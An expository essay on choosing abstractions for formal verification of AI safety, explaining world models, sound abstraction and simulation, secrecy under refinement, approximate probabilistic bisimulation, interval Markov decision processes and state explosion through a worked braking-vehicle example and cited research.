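# Choosing system abstractions for the formal verification of AI safety

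## What is a proof about an AI system a proof of?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property, usually that it never does some particular bad thing. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. Over the past decade, researchers have been trying to extend it to systems that contain neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. Its appeal is that a proof covers every case that a description of the system allows, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

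A proof that an AI system is safe is a proof about a formal model of the system, because nobody can do mathematics directly on a vehicle or a data centre. Someone first has to build the model out of numbers, sets and rules, and decide what to leave out, what to group together and where the system ends. Both this process of simplification and the resulting model are called an abstraction. The conclusions anyone may draw from the proof about the real system depend on these modelling decisions.

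### States, transitions and specifications

Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle d metres away. At each step, a network turns the camera image into a distance reading. If the reading is 3 metres or less, the vehicle stops immediately. Otherwise, it moves 2 metres forward. The vehicle must not hit the obstacle.

A state is everything the formal model records about one moment, which here is the single number d. A transition is a permitted move from one state to the next. Here, it leaves d unchanged when the reading r is at most 3 and reduces d by 2 when r is greater than 3. A specification is a precise statement of the property to prove, in the formal model's terms, which in this case is that d stays above zero in every state the vehicle can reach. The formal model must still define the distances from which the vehicle may start and how r depends on d, which involves the network.

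Once the formal model is complete, there are two main ways to produce a proof. In model checking, an algorithm systematically checks every state of the model, which is typically finite. In deductive verification, a person or a program writes a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows logically. *Quest for correctness*, an RWTH Aachen lecture on model checking, warns that any verification of this kind is "only as good as the model of the system".

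*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier as taking three inputs: a formal model S of the system, a formal model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier answers yes or no, and a no normally comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that ends in a violation of Φ. In the field's traditional successes, S was nearly ready-made, since the system was a C program or a circuit in a hardware description language, and most of the modelling work was making it smaller. E also had a clean interface to S. A neural network driving through rush-hour traffic, trained on millions of data points, has neither a ready-made model nor a clean interface to its environment, so the people verifying it have to invent much more of S and E themselves.

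### Why the real system stays outside

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked whether a proof that the warning system was correct would have prevented this, and saw no reason to think it would have. A proof of correctness relates two formal descriptions, the program and the specification. People write both using the same model of the world, and in this case the model left out the moonrise. The program therefore behaved correctly by the standards of that model, even though the warning was false.

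Smith distinguished this from a simpler failure, in which the specification does not capture what its author wanted. Suppose the specification for a factoring program is "given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C". A program that always returns 1 and C meets it, and a proof of this would be valid. If the specification is changed to rule out the number 1, a program that returns −1 and −C still passes. Smith granted that trying to prove something often exposes such mistakes, because it forces people to write down the formal model. But Smith thought the result should be called "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", and that even a complete set of such proofs for nuclear launch systems would be no reason to feel safer.

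Ladkin, in a reply to Smith, called this a drastic conclusion. The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith in 1988 and argued that program verification is impossible in principle, because a program sits in the memory of a physical computer and is not a mathematical object. Paulson recounts the episode with some bafflement in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), and Fetzer's argument does seem too broad, since it would equally rule out calculating the load on a bridge. Paulson's own position is more workable. People who verify a security architecture typically assume that the encryption underneath it is unbreakable, and every such assumption must be addressed somehow, though not necessarily by formal proof. Smith and Fetzer are still right that the proof is not about the physical machine. That does not make the proof worthless, but its value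 depends on separate evidence about how the formal model relates to the machine.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan for formally verifying AI safety. The plan has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

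A verifier needs a world model to rule out outcomes such as collisions. Without one, it can only handle statements about inputs and outputs, for instance that the braking network never gives a reading above 3 metres for some set of images. Whether there is a collision also depends on how the output affects the vehicle and on what happens in the street. The paper's definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate, which means including all the behaviours that can really occur and perhaps some that cannot. The model does not have to describe the world completely. How much detail is enough depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the options on a scale from having no world model to proving things for all possible worlds.

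Their worked examples show how different two world models can be. For an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. For a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model has to capture how molecular structure relates to disease. An engineer might write out the first model in full, but the second includes a good part of biology.

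The verifier may prove that a violation never occurs, or it may give a weaker guarantee, either an upper bound on the probability of a violation or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows. With a formal proof, the trusted part can stay small, because a few hundred lines of code are enough to check the proof, however long it took to find.

AI has made proof search much easier. *ProofStudio* (2026), which describes a browser tool for five proof assistants, mentions a large collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with accompanying Lean formalizations. It also repeats the old distinction between verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, and validation, which checks whether the statement captures the intended requirement. *AutoAssumption* (2026) applies Lean to algorithms for running machine-learning software.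 Lean checks each proof against the problem statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what the field means by the problem. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British public research programme for AI-assisted verification, that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit those most carefully.

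### From the formal model to the deployed system

According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a proof rests on the chosen property and the formal model, on the assumptions and simplifications behind them, and on a match between what was formalised and what is actually in use. The match is the hard one to pin down. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, do so with four ingredients. Let w be the real system and e the conditions it meets in operation. Let m be the formal model and x the material that went into the design, such as training data. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x, and mathematics or computation can establish it. An operational guarantee G is a claim about w and e that observation could refute. An assumption A is a condition on all four together. The scheme is then:

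(m, x) satisfies Ĝ, and (w, e, m, x) satisfies A ⇒ (w, e) satisfies G.

For the braking vehicle, Ĝ is the claim that d stays above zero in every reachable state of the formal model. G is the claim that this vehicle, on this street, in this weather, does not hit the obstacle. A must include every assumption needed to get from Ĝ to G: that the real vehicle's brakes stop it within a negligible distance, that it travels no more than 2 metres in a step, and that the network's readings on the street relate to the true distance as they do in the formal model.

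The implication runs one way, so if A fails, the vehicle may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so. The implication holds only if A contains every condition that the step from Ĝ to G needs, and a proof checker will not detect a missing one. Li and colleagues also require each assumption to be falsifiable, which rules out phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably". Their example is "no distribution shift", the assumption that what the system observes in operation follows the same statistical pattern as the data used to design it, which engineers can test and may find to be false.

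An assumption can also hold only most of the time. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems (systems in which software controls physical equipment) to find out which assumptions people make. Of these papers, 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control, and 25 with runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates. The team found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gave each assumption one or more of 14 subject tags, for a total of 637 tags.

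| Subject of the assumption | Share of the 637 tags |
|---|---|
| The chosen abstraction (properties of the mathematical representation) | 35.5% |
| Validity of the formal model over the stated operating conditions | 14.3% |
| Sensing and perception, together | 8.5% |
| Neural networks (regularity and architecture, together) | about 4% |

Half of the tags concern the formal model itself or its fit to the world. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees. This is odd, because a missed obstacle is often what makes a vehicle unsafe. One paper in the survey states its sensing assumption explicitly. Its safety guarantee holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. Many safety guarantees also held only from a declared set of starting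 states, a gap that remains in the braking example.

The percentages are uncertain because Li and colleagues tagged by hand, and they warn that the abstraction tag may have become a catch-all that included assumptions about sensors and networks. Page limits may also explain some of the omissions. Neither caveat helps someone who wants to rely on one of these proofs much, because nobody will think to test an assumption about the camera that is left unstated inside "the model".

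### The choices an abstraction involves

The most visible choice is which variables to keep. The braking model keeps d and drops the vehicle's weight, the road surface, the light and everyone else on the street. In Smith's example, a drug-dosing program takes account of the patient's weight and ignores the patient's taste in music. Most omissions are as harmless as that one, but some are serious, such as leaving the moon out of the model behind a missile-warning system. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the relevant variables in city traffic, let alone describe how they behave.

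The formal model also merges states that differ in reality. It treats every situation in which the obstacle is 10 metres away as the same state, whether the obstacle is a wall in sunshine or a grey van in fog. Smith gives the example of automatic traffic lights, which use metal detectors under the road and so treat "vehicle" and "enough metal" as one category, leaving cyclists waiting a long time. The braking model also simplifies time and action, with nothing between one time step and the next and no way to brake gently. A formal model's granularity is how finely it distinguishes states, times and actions.

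Someone then has to draw the boundary of the system. If the system is the network alone, the specification has to define a correct distance reading for every possible image, and for a module that tells people from other objects, it is hard to know how to start writing a specification. Seshia and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary around the whole vehicle, because "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state and mentions no learned component. This fits an older principle from software engineering. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) places requirements in the environment, as conditions on the world outside the machine to be built. People care about the gap between bumper and obstacle, which is in that environment. With the wider boundary, the formal model must also include the brakes, road and camera in some form, as parts of a closed loop in which each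 reading changes the vehicle's position and so the next image.

A formal model can treat whatever it does not determine in two ways. The first is nondeterminism, which allows several next steps without specifying how likely each is, so the proof must cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can describe both accurately and intelligibly. Seshia and colleagues warn that in a setting as open as city traffic, it is likely to produce many spurious counterexamples, violations that could never happen in reality. The second is to attach probabilities, usually derived from data. The choice changes what the proof guarantees. A nondeterministic model might support the claim that the vehicle never collides, provided the reading error stays within a fixed bound, while a probabilistic one might support the claim that the probability of a collision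 is at most ε. Li and colleagues complain that papers often encode random error as a fixed bound in a way that leaves the remaining risk unclear.

Idealisation is easy to confuse with omission, but it keeps a part of the system in the model and makes it perfect. The braking model idealises the brakes by assuming that the vehicle "halts at once", which no vehicle does. Unbreakable encryption is also an idealisation. Assuming instant braking may be sensible if the true stopping distance is tiny next to the 2-metre step, but somebody has to measure real brakes to find out.

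The system itself does not determine any of these choices. *AutoAssumption* uses a language model to break algorithms down into the assumptions their proofs rely on, and reports that some assumptions, such as how the graphics processor is structured, can be stated at several levels of detail or remain implicit. A second attempt at the same algorithm could produce a different set of assumptions and still prove the same result.

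## When does a proof about a formal model hold for the real system?

A safety proof about a formal model can hold for the real system even if the model omits almost all of the system's details, as long as it includes all of the system's behaviour. Formally, this condition is called simulation, which requires the model to have a matching step for every step the concrete system can take.

### Matching every step

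Suppose the vehicle in the braking example starts more than 4.5 metres from the obstacle, and each of the network's readings is within half a metre of the true distance d. Since d can be any number, the concrete system has infinitely many states, which the following abstraction sorts into four groups.

| Abstract state | Distance d in metres | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Far | more than 4.5 | Far, Near |
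| Near | more than 2.5, up to 4.5 | Near, Close |
| Close | more than 0, up to 2.5 | Close |
| Collided | 0 or less | Collided |

From Far, every reading is above 3, so the vehicle moves and ends up more than 2.5 metres away. From Near, it may stop or move, because at 3.2 metres the reading could be 2.9 or 3.4. A move from Near ends between 0.5 and 2.5 metres from the obstacle. From Close, no reading exceeds 3, so the vehicle stays where it is. No transition leads from the other three states to Collided, so the vehicle never collides in the formal model.

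To carry this result over to the concrete system, write h(s) for the abstract state that stands for a concrete state s. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, set two conditions:

1. If the concrete system can start in s, the formal model can start in h(s).
2. If the concrete system can step from s to t, the formal model can step from h(s) to h(t).

A formal model that meets both conditions is a sound abstraction, so if the model is safe, the concrete system is too. To see why, let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be any run of the concrete system. By condition 1, the formal model can start in h(s₀). By condition 2, it can then move through h(s₁), …, h(sₙ). The sequence h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(sₙ) is therefore a run of the formal model. No run of the formal model reaches Collided, so h(sₙ) is not Collided. Since h maps every real collision to Collided, sₙ is not a collision.

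The formal model may also allow runs that the real system cannot produce. For example, the table allows the vehicle to stay in Far forever, which is impossible for a vehicle that covers 2 metres per step. So a violation in the formal model may be a spurious counterexample.

One example in the 1994 paper is a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Checking it directly was impractical, so Clarke and colleagues replaced one of the factors and the result with their remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 in turn. Together, these remainders identify any 16-bit result, and the whole check took just under 30 minutes. However, a circuit that always reported an overflow would have passed. To catch this error, the team used another abstraction, which kept only the number of binary digits in each value. It was too coarse to check the product but sufficient to determine, in all but borderline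 cases, whether an overflow should occur.

Clarke and colleagues computed their abstractions directly from the program text, without building the concrete system's full set of states. The technique comes from abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. For example, if we know only that d lies between 9 and 11, then after a 2-metre move we know that it lies between 7 and 9. To be sound, the description after each operation must include every value that the real operation could produce, which is condition 2 in another form. The method can produce false alarms. According to the overview *Abstract Interpretation*, no tool can be sound, always finish and avoid false alarms for all programs, though some industrial tools produce very few for particular families of programs.

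In all these cases the concrete system is itself a mathematical object, such as a program or a circuit description, so people can prove condition 2. For a physical vehicle, condition 2 is an empirical claim and belongs among the assumptions that Li and colleagues labelled A. Evidence can still refute it, and a single recorded step from Far to Collided would be enough.

### Properties that need more than simulation

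The theorem covers any statement about what happens on every run, if the statement is in a suitable temporal logic (a formal language for describing behaviour over time). It does not cover statements that something *can* happen. Suppose the vehicle starts exactly 10 metres away and must be able to stop more than 2.5 metres away to leave room for a passenger's wheelchair ramp. The table contains a run that does this by going from Far to Near and staying in Near. The real vehicle passes through 10, 8, 6 and 4 metres. At 4 metres the reading is at least 3.5, so the vehicle always moves on to 2 metres, which is too close for the ramp. The run in the table exists only because Near also includes distances such as 3.2 metres, where the vehicle might stop. The claim that an operator can always shut an AI system down has the same form, so even if it is proved in a sound abstraction, it might not hold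 for the real system.

Claims of this kind need an under-approximation, which contains only behaviour that the concrete system definitely has. You can build one by allowing a step between two abstract states only if every concrete state in the first can step to one in the second. Staying in Near fails this test, because the vehicle cannot stay at 4 metres. Clarke and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by proving that the system will make progress, which is a stronger claim than that it might.

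A specification that something good eventually happens is a claim about every run, but the theorem transfers it only to runs that continue forever. Suppose the vehicle must eventually get within 4.5 metres of the obstacle, but its software freezes at 10 metres and the concrete system has no next step. Condition 2 requires nothing of the formal model at that point, so the modelled vehicle could still get within 4.5 metres even though the real one never does. Someone therefore has to show separately that the concrete system never gets stuck.

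The table has the opposite problem. It cannot be used to prove that the vehicle always arrives, even though the vehicle does, because the table allows it to stay in Far forever. The usual remedy is a ranking function, a quantity that decreases at every step but cannot decrease forever. Here d works, since it falls by 2 metres at each step in Far.

Bisimulation avoids both the false possibilities and the false delays by requiring every concrete step from s to have a counterpart from h(s) in the formal model, and every step from h(s) to have a counterpart from s. If the network's readings were perfect, groups 2 metres wide would satisfy this, because every distance above 5 and up to 7 metres leads to one above 3 and up to 5. With a half-metre reading error they no longer do, because the vehicle may stop at 3.2 metres but not at 4.8, and both distances are in the same group. Grumberg (2002),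 in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes between weak preservation, where truth in the formal model implies truth in the concrete system, and strong preservation, where the reverse also holds. Clarke and colleagues proved strong preservation for an even stricter two-way condition, but in their experience it generally left very little room for simplification.

### Secrets

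Secrecy proved for a formal model can fail in a real system that the model simulates, even when every safety property carries over. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a small example. The formal model can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Someone who sees a 1 learns nothing, because a 1 was possible whatever the secret was. Suppose the real system always outputs the secret bit. Each of its runs is also a run of the formal model, so the model is a sound abstraction, but the real system's output reveals the secret.

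Over-approximation affects proofs about collisions and secrecy differently. A collision proof must show that the model's extra behaviours are also safe, so they can only make the result stronger. In a secrecy proof, the extra behaviours hide the real ones, and that protection disappears if the real system never behaves that way.

Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a requirement on a whole set of runs rather than on each run separately. A hyperproperty that holds for a formal model also holds for a system with fewer behaviours if it is subset-closed, meaning that whenever a set of runs satisfies it, every subset of those runs does too. One such requirement is observational determinism, which requires any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start to look the same throughout. The formal model in the example fails this requirement, as it should. A verifier can check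 requirements of this kind by running two copies of the system side by side and treating any visible difference between them as an ordinary safety violation.

Observational determinism forbids even harmless visible randomness. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, use a looser definition of secrecy but require the real system to match the formal model more closely. Everything an observer can see the real system do must be possible in the formal model, and the real system must also be able to match each step of the formal model. If both conditions hold, any secret that is safe in the formal model is also safe in the real system. The leaking system above fails the second condition because the formal model can output 1 when the secret is 0 and the real system cannot.

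An information-flow proof covers only what the observer in the formal model can see. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked information-flow proof that covers 8,830 lines of C code. According to slides from its developers (NICTA, 2013), the proof does not cover timing channels, so it does not rule out someone learning secrets by measuring how long the kernel takes to respond.

### When the match is only approximate

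Physical systems rarely match a formal model exactly. In 2007, Girard and Pappas relaxed bisimulation for systems with continuous quantities, so that matching runs only have to stay within some distance ε of each other. The specification then has to be stricter by ε. Suppose the real vehicle is never more than 0.3 metres closer to the obstacle than the formal model says, perhaps because its brakes take a moment to work. Proving that the formal model's d stays above 0.3 then shows that the real d stays above zero. With half-metre reading errors, the formal model's d stays above 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.2 metres. The four-state table is too coarse for this proof because Close includes every distance down to zero. It would need another boundary, for instance at 0.5 metres.

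The value of ε must hold for the entire run, and small errors can add up. If the vehicle covers 2.05 metres per step in reality and 2 metres in the formal model, the two positions are 2 metres apart after 40 steps. The formal model may stop 0.5 metres from the obstacle, so nobody can prove that it satisfies a specification tightened by 2 metres.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes both tightening the specification and the alternative of putting the error inside the formal model. For example, each move in the formal model can cover anywhere from 2 to 2.05 metres. If the vehicle moves only when it is more than 2.5 metres from the obstacle, it always ends up more than 0.45 metres away, however long the approach was. This works better than tightening the specification because each new reading measures the true distance, so earlier errors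 no longer matter.

### Transferring probabilities

Exact two-way matching is particularly fragile when the formal model contains probabilities. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard definition, in which two states are probabilistically bisimilar if they have the same observable properties and move to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. An arbitrarily small change in a single probability can break this equivalence, which is a serious drawback when the probabilities are estimated from data.

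*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) uses a version of bisimulation with a tolerance ε. If a state moves into some set of states with probability p, its counterpart must move into the states matching that set with probability at least p − ε. For any event that depends only on what is observable during the first k steps, the probabilities in the two systems then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is never more than kε. The paper illustrates this with a toy weather process, replacing its continuous humidity model with a finite one at ε = 0.001. The finite model gave a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days in the next three, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact answer is 0.365845, so the actual error was about 0.0004.

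The definition of the tolerance ε matters a great deal. Some papers compare probabilities only for sets of states that contain every match of every member. Bian and Abate use a long chain of states to show how this can go wrong. Neighbours in the chain behave almost identically, but the two ends behave in opposite ways. One system jumps to one end and is certain to reach a marked state, say a crash, on the next step, while the other jumps to the far end and never reaches it. Because neighbours match, any set that qualifies for comparison must include the whole chain or none of it. Both systems enter the chain with probability 1, so they pass the test however small ε is, even though their probabilities of crashing within two steps are 1 and 0.

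An interval Markov decision process represents uncertainty in the formal model as ranges of probabilities. For example, a model of a vehicle might have three states, Driving, Stopped and Collided, where the vehicle never leaves Stopped or Collided. At each step in Driving, it collides with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003, stops with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and otherwise keeps driving. The probabilities are given as ranges because Driving groups together many concrete situations, such as wet and dry roads.

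To find an upper bound, imagine an opponent who picks the probabilities at every step and wants a collision. The opponent picks 0.003 for colliding and 0.2 for stopping, which leaves 0.797 for driving on. If v is the probability of an eventual collision from Driving, then

v = 0.003 + 0.797v, so v = 0.003 / 0.203 ≈ 1.5%.

The most favourable choices give 0.001 / 0.301, or about 0.3%. The true probability lies between these two figures if the real probabilities stay within the ranges at every step, whatever has happened before. This example has no choice of action. A fuller version might let the vehicle drive fast or slowly, with separate ranges for each. If the formal model does not specify how to choose between them, the bound has to cover every way of choosing.

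The ranges must hold for every concrete situation in the group, not just on average. If the probability of a collision is 0.05 per step in fog, the range in the example is wrong, even if the average over a year of driving is 0.002.

Dalrymple and colleagues compress the idea of a sound abstraction into one line in a footnote:

f ; a ≼ a ; g

Here f takes a concrete state to a probability distribution over the next concrete states, and g does the same for abstract states. The relation a links each concrete state to the abstract states that represent it, and the semicolon means "and then". On the left, the concrete system takes a step, and then the relation a translates the result into abstract terms. On the right, the translation comes first, and then the formal model takes a step. The symbol ≼ means, roughly, that the right-hand side must allow for everything on the left. Without probabilities,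 this is condition 2. With interval probabilities, the real probability of moving into each group must lie within the stated range.

The paper's more ambitious proposals include world models proven to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Such a proof would establish much of what is otherwise assumed about the vehicle, although Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense. The proof would still depend on an accurate description of the particular vehicle.

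### A small chance of error at every step

Sometimes we can't give a tolerance or range that always holds, and can say only that the formal model is rarely wrong. The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound is for this case, with ε now meaning the highest chance of an error at any one step. The first real step has a match in the formal model with probability at least 1 − ε. If it does, the second step also has a match with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on. Multiplying these gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that all n steps have matches, in which case the preservation proof applies.

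The bound is pessimistic because it counts every unmatched step as a violation, and many such steps would be harmless. Tightening it requires knowing more about the errors. Bian and Abate give an example that attains the bound exactly, in which the formal model never fails and the real system fails with probability ε at each step. With ε = 0.001, the real system has about a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

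The derivation also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been no error so far*. An error rate averaged over many runs is weaker evidence. For example, the formal model could be wrong exactly once in each of 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps, at a different step each time. At any given step it is wrong in only 0.1% of the runs, but every run contains an error, so the guarantee applies to none of them. Errors are much less harmful when they cluster in a few runs. If the formal model is wrong throughout 0.1% of runs and right throughout the rest, the specification holds in at least 99.9% of all runs.

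The value of ε must also be right for the situations that the AI system itself brings about. Suppose engineers measure ε with one controller, then switch to another because it scores better in the formal model. The new controller may score better partly because it tends to steer towards situations where the formal model is too optimistic. The measured ε would then be too low.

Long runs require very small values of ε. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε can be at most about 1 in 100,000. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so the same guarantee for one hour requires an ε of at most about 1 in 3.6 million. For any fixed ε above zero, the bound approaches zero as the run gets longer. The three-state vehicle's risk, however, never exceeds 1.5%, however long the run, because the vehicle is far more likely to stop than to crash and is safe once it has stopped.

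## How fine must a formal model be, and what does finer detail cost?

A sound abstraction includes every real collision, but a coarse one may also include collisions that never happen in reality, and then the proof fails. Finer detail can remove these spurious counterexamples, but it adds states to check. According to *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018), a model that is too fine may have more states than a computer can handle.

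### Cells and their boundaries

Assume now that the braking vehicle's readings are always correct. The vehicle stops when it is 3 metres or less from the obstacle and otherwise moves 2 metres forward. If the model divides the road into cells 5 metres long, the cell nearest the obstacle contains every distance above 0 and up to 5 metres, so the vehicle stops in one part of that cell and moves in the other.

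A common analysis treats the network's choice and the vehicle's motion separately. It first computes which commands the network can give somewhere in the cell, in this case both "stop" and "move". It then computes where each command can take a vehicle from anywhere in the cell. A 2-metre move from between 0 and 5 metres ends between −2 and 3 metres, so the formal model has a step from this cell to Collided. The real vehicle cannot take this step, because it would have to move from 2 metres or less, and it moves only from above 3 metres.

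With 1-metre cells and a boundary at 3 metres, the vehicle does the same thing throughout each cell. It stops in the three nearest cells and moves from the 3–4 metre cell to the 1–2 metre cell. No cell leads to Collided, so the proof succeeds.

It would also succeed with only two cells, one up to 3 metres and one for everything beyond, because a move from beyond 3 metres always ends beyond 1 metre. The position of the boundaries can matter more than the width of the cells. For example, 2-metre cells work if the boundaries are at 0, 2 and 4 metres, but if they are at 1.5 and 3.5 metres, the cell between them produces another spurious collision. The correct boundary is easy to find here because it follows from the braking rule, but a trained network has no such rule in its code, and finding where its output changes itself takes a lot of computation.

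### State explosion

If a formal model divides a 100-metre road into one-metre cells, a vehicle's position can take 100 values. Adding the vehicle's speed, and a cyclist's position and speed in each of two directions, brings the model to six variables. With 100 cells for each variable, there are 100⁶ = 10¹² combinations. Storing one byte for each combination would take a terabyte, and halving the cell width in every variable would multiply the number of combinations by 64. This growth is known as state explosion.

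A probabilistic formal model also needs the probabilities of moving from each cell to the others, and an interval Markov decision process needs a lower and an upper limit on each probability. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) describes a tool that builds such models on many processors in parallel, and reports tests on a machine with 128 processor cores and 2 terabytes of memory.

| System | Variables | Cells | Memory for transitions between cells | Time to compute the bounds, once built |
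|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 3 | 7,938 | 7.4 GB | 286 seconds |
| Vehicle, with finer heading and controls | 3 | 15,435 | 92.6 GB | 5,933 seconds |
| Building climate control | 7 | 107,163 | 91.9 GB | over 24 hours |
| Scaling test | 14 | 16,384 | 2.2 GB | 68 seconds |

The finer vehicle model has about twice as many cells and about three times as many possible control inputs, and it took 21 times as long. The building model has 21 cells for each of two variables and only 3 for each of the other five. The scaling test has more variables (14) but fewer cells (2¹⁴, or 16,384), because it divides each variable into only two cells. At that granularity, the formal model of the road would show only whether the vehicle was in the near or far half. The six-variable street model would have about nine million times as many cells as the building model.

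Running time depends on more than the number of states. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) reports total running times of 95 to 144 seconds on a standard laptop for formal models with 2.2 to 3.3 million states. The systems are machines with random timers, and a likely reason for the speed is that each state has few possible successors. A state in a vehicle model can have a great many, because random noise can carry the vehicle into many different cells.

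*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of transition probabilities by storing them separately for each variable. Its largest example is a robot with four variables and 30 cells for each, or 810,000 cells in all. For each starting cell and action, an ordinary interval model may need a probability range for each of the 810,000 possible next cells, while the factored version needs only 4 × 30 = 120 ranges. The factored version took up 3.4 gigabytes instead of 80, and building it took between 333 and 8,221 seconds on a personal computer where the ordinary version ran out of memory.

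The factored model works only if the random disturbances to different variables are independent. A gust of wind that pushes a vehicle sideways and slows it down at the same time would violate this condition. Nazeri and colleagues prove that if the probabilities do not factor in this way, the factored model cannot be sound, however wide its ranges are.

### What finer cells buy

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, measured the benefit of finer cells for a simple wheeled robot that has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Their method computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success from each cell. These are the results for interval Markov decision processes:

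| Cells | Average gap between the bounds | Time to compute the controller and bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 901 | 0.156 | 0.6 minutes |
| 2,026 | 0.064 | 2.2 minutes |
| 3,601 | 0.064 | 7.9 minutes |
| 5,626 | 0.048 | 16.9 minutes |

From the first row to the last, the gap shrinks to about a third and the time grows 27-fold. Going from 2,026 to 3,601 cells did not shrink the gap. This may be because the two grids have boundaries in different places, so the finer grid does not simply divide the coarser one's cells.

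Changing the kind of formal model helped more than adding cells. Suppose a fifth of the possible disturbances always take the robot into either cell A or cell B. The probability of landing in one of the two is then at least 0.2. An interval model with separate ranges for A and B may allow zero for each, because no disturbance is certain to lead to A or certain to lead to B. Gracia and Lahijanian therefore store the probability of landing in the pair and leave the choice between A and B nondeterministic. With 2,026 cells, their model gave an average gap of 0.033 in 1.6 minutes, a smaller gap in less time than the interval model with 5,626 cells.

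Coarse cells also make a formal model's predictions less precise over time. Suppose the braking vehicle starts exactly 100 metres from the obstacle and moves 2 metres per step, in a formal model with 5-metre cells. Depending on where in a cell the vehicle is, a step can end in the same cell or the next one, so the formal model must allow both every time. After 10 steps, the real vehicle is 80 metres away, but the formal model allows anything from 45 to 100 metres. This is harmless if the only question is whether the vehicle ever collides, but it would ruin a proof about when the vehicle reaches a crossing.

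The same problem affects probabilities. An ordinary finite Markov decision process uses a single probability for each transition, calculated at one representative point in the cell. For these models, Wooding and Lavaei give the following limit on the error in the probability that the specification holds:

error ≤ K × H × L × η

Here K is the number of steps, H measures how quickly the transition probabilities change from one state to another, L is the volume of the state space and η is the cell width. Keeping the same accuracy for ten times as many steps requires cells a tenth as wide, which in six variables means a million times as many cells. No cell width can maintain that accuracy if the run never ends.

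Interval models avoid this formula because their probability ranges already cover the variation within each cell. But they can still give useless answers about runs that never end. Nazeri and colleagues estimate the ranges from samples, and no finite number of samples can show that a transition is impossible. The upper limit on every transition's probability is therefore above zero, including for transitions into unsafe cells. The worst case then includes a small risk of failure at every step, so the worst-case probability of staying safe forever is zero for every controller and any amount of data, even if the real system is almost certain to stay safe. A known hard limit on the size of the disturbances can fix this by ruling out some transitions.

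### Does coarse-graining undermine the guarantee?

These results bear on an objection to plans like that of Dalrymple and colleagues. A realistic world model has far too many states and actions to enumerate. A verifier could stop when it runs out of computing resources, leaving some combinations unchecked. Otherwise, someone has to merge states (coarse-graining) until the check is feasible, and the guarantee then seems to depend on how well they merged them.

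Defenders of the plan agree that coarse-graining is essential and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But they reply that the bounds can be sound at any granularity, relative to the detailed formal model, and that poor coarse-graining makes them loose. If the best bound anyone can prove on the probability of a catastrophe is 40%, nobody deploys the system, so the project fails without causing harm.

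The reply holds for abstractions computed by a sound method. The 5-metre cells produced a false alarm about a safe vehicle, but they could not have cleared a dangerous one. However, a sound method needs information about every state in a cell, including states nobody sampled. Nazeri and colleagues assume a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the current state changes slightly. If engineers set this limit too low, the ranges may be too narrow, and the resulting bound may be wrong rather than loose. The same issue arises when a learning algorithm proposes the cells, because someone still has to compute sound transitions between them.

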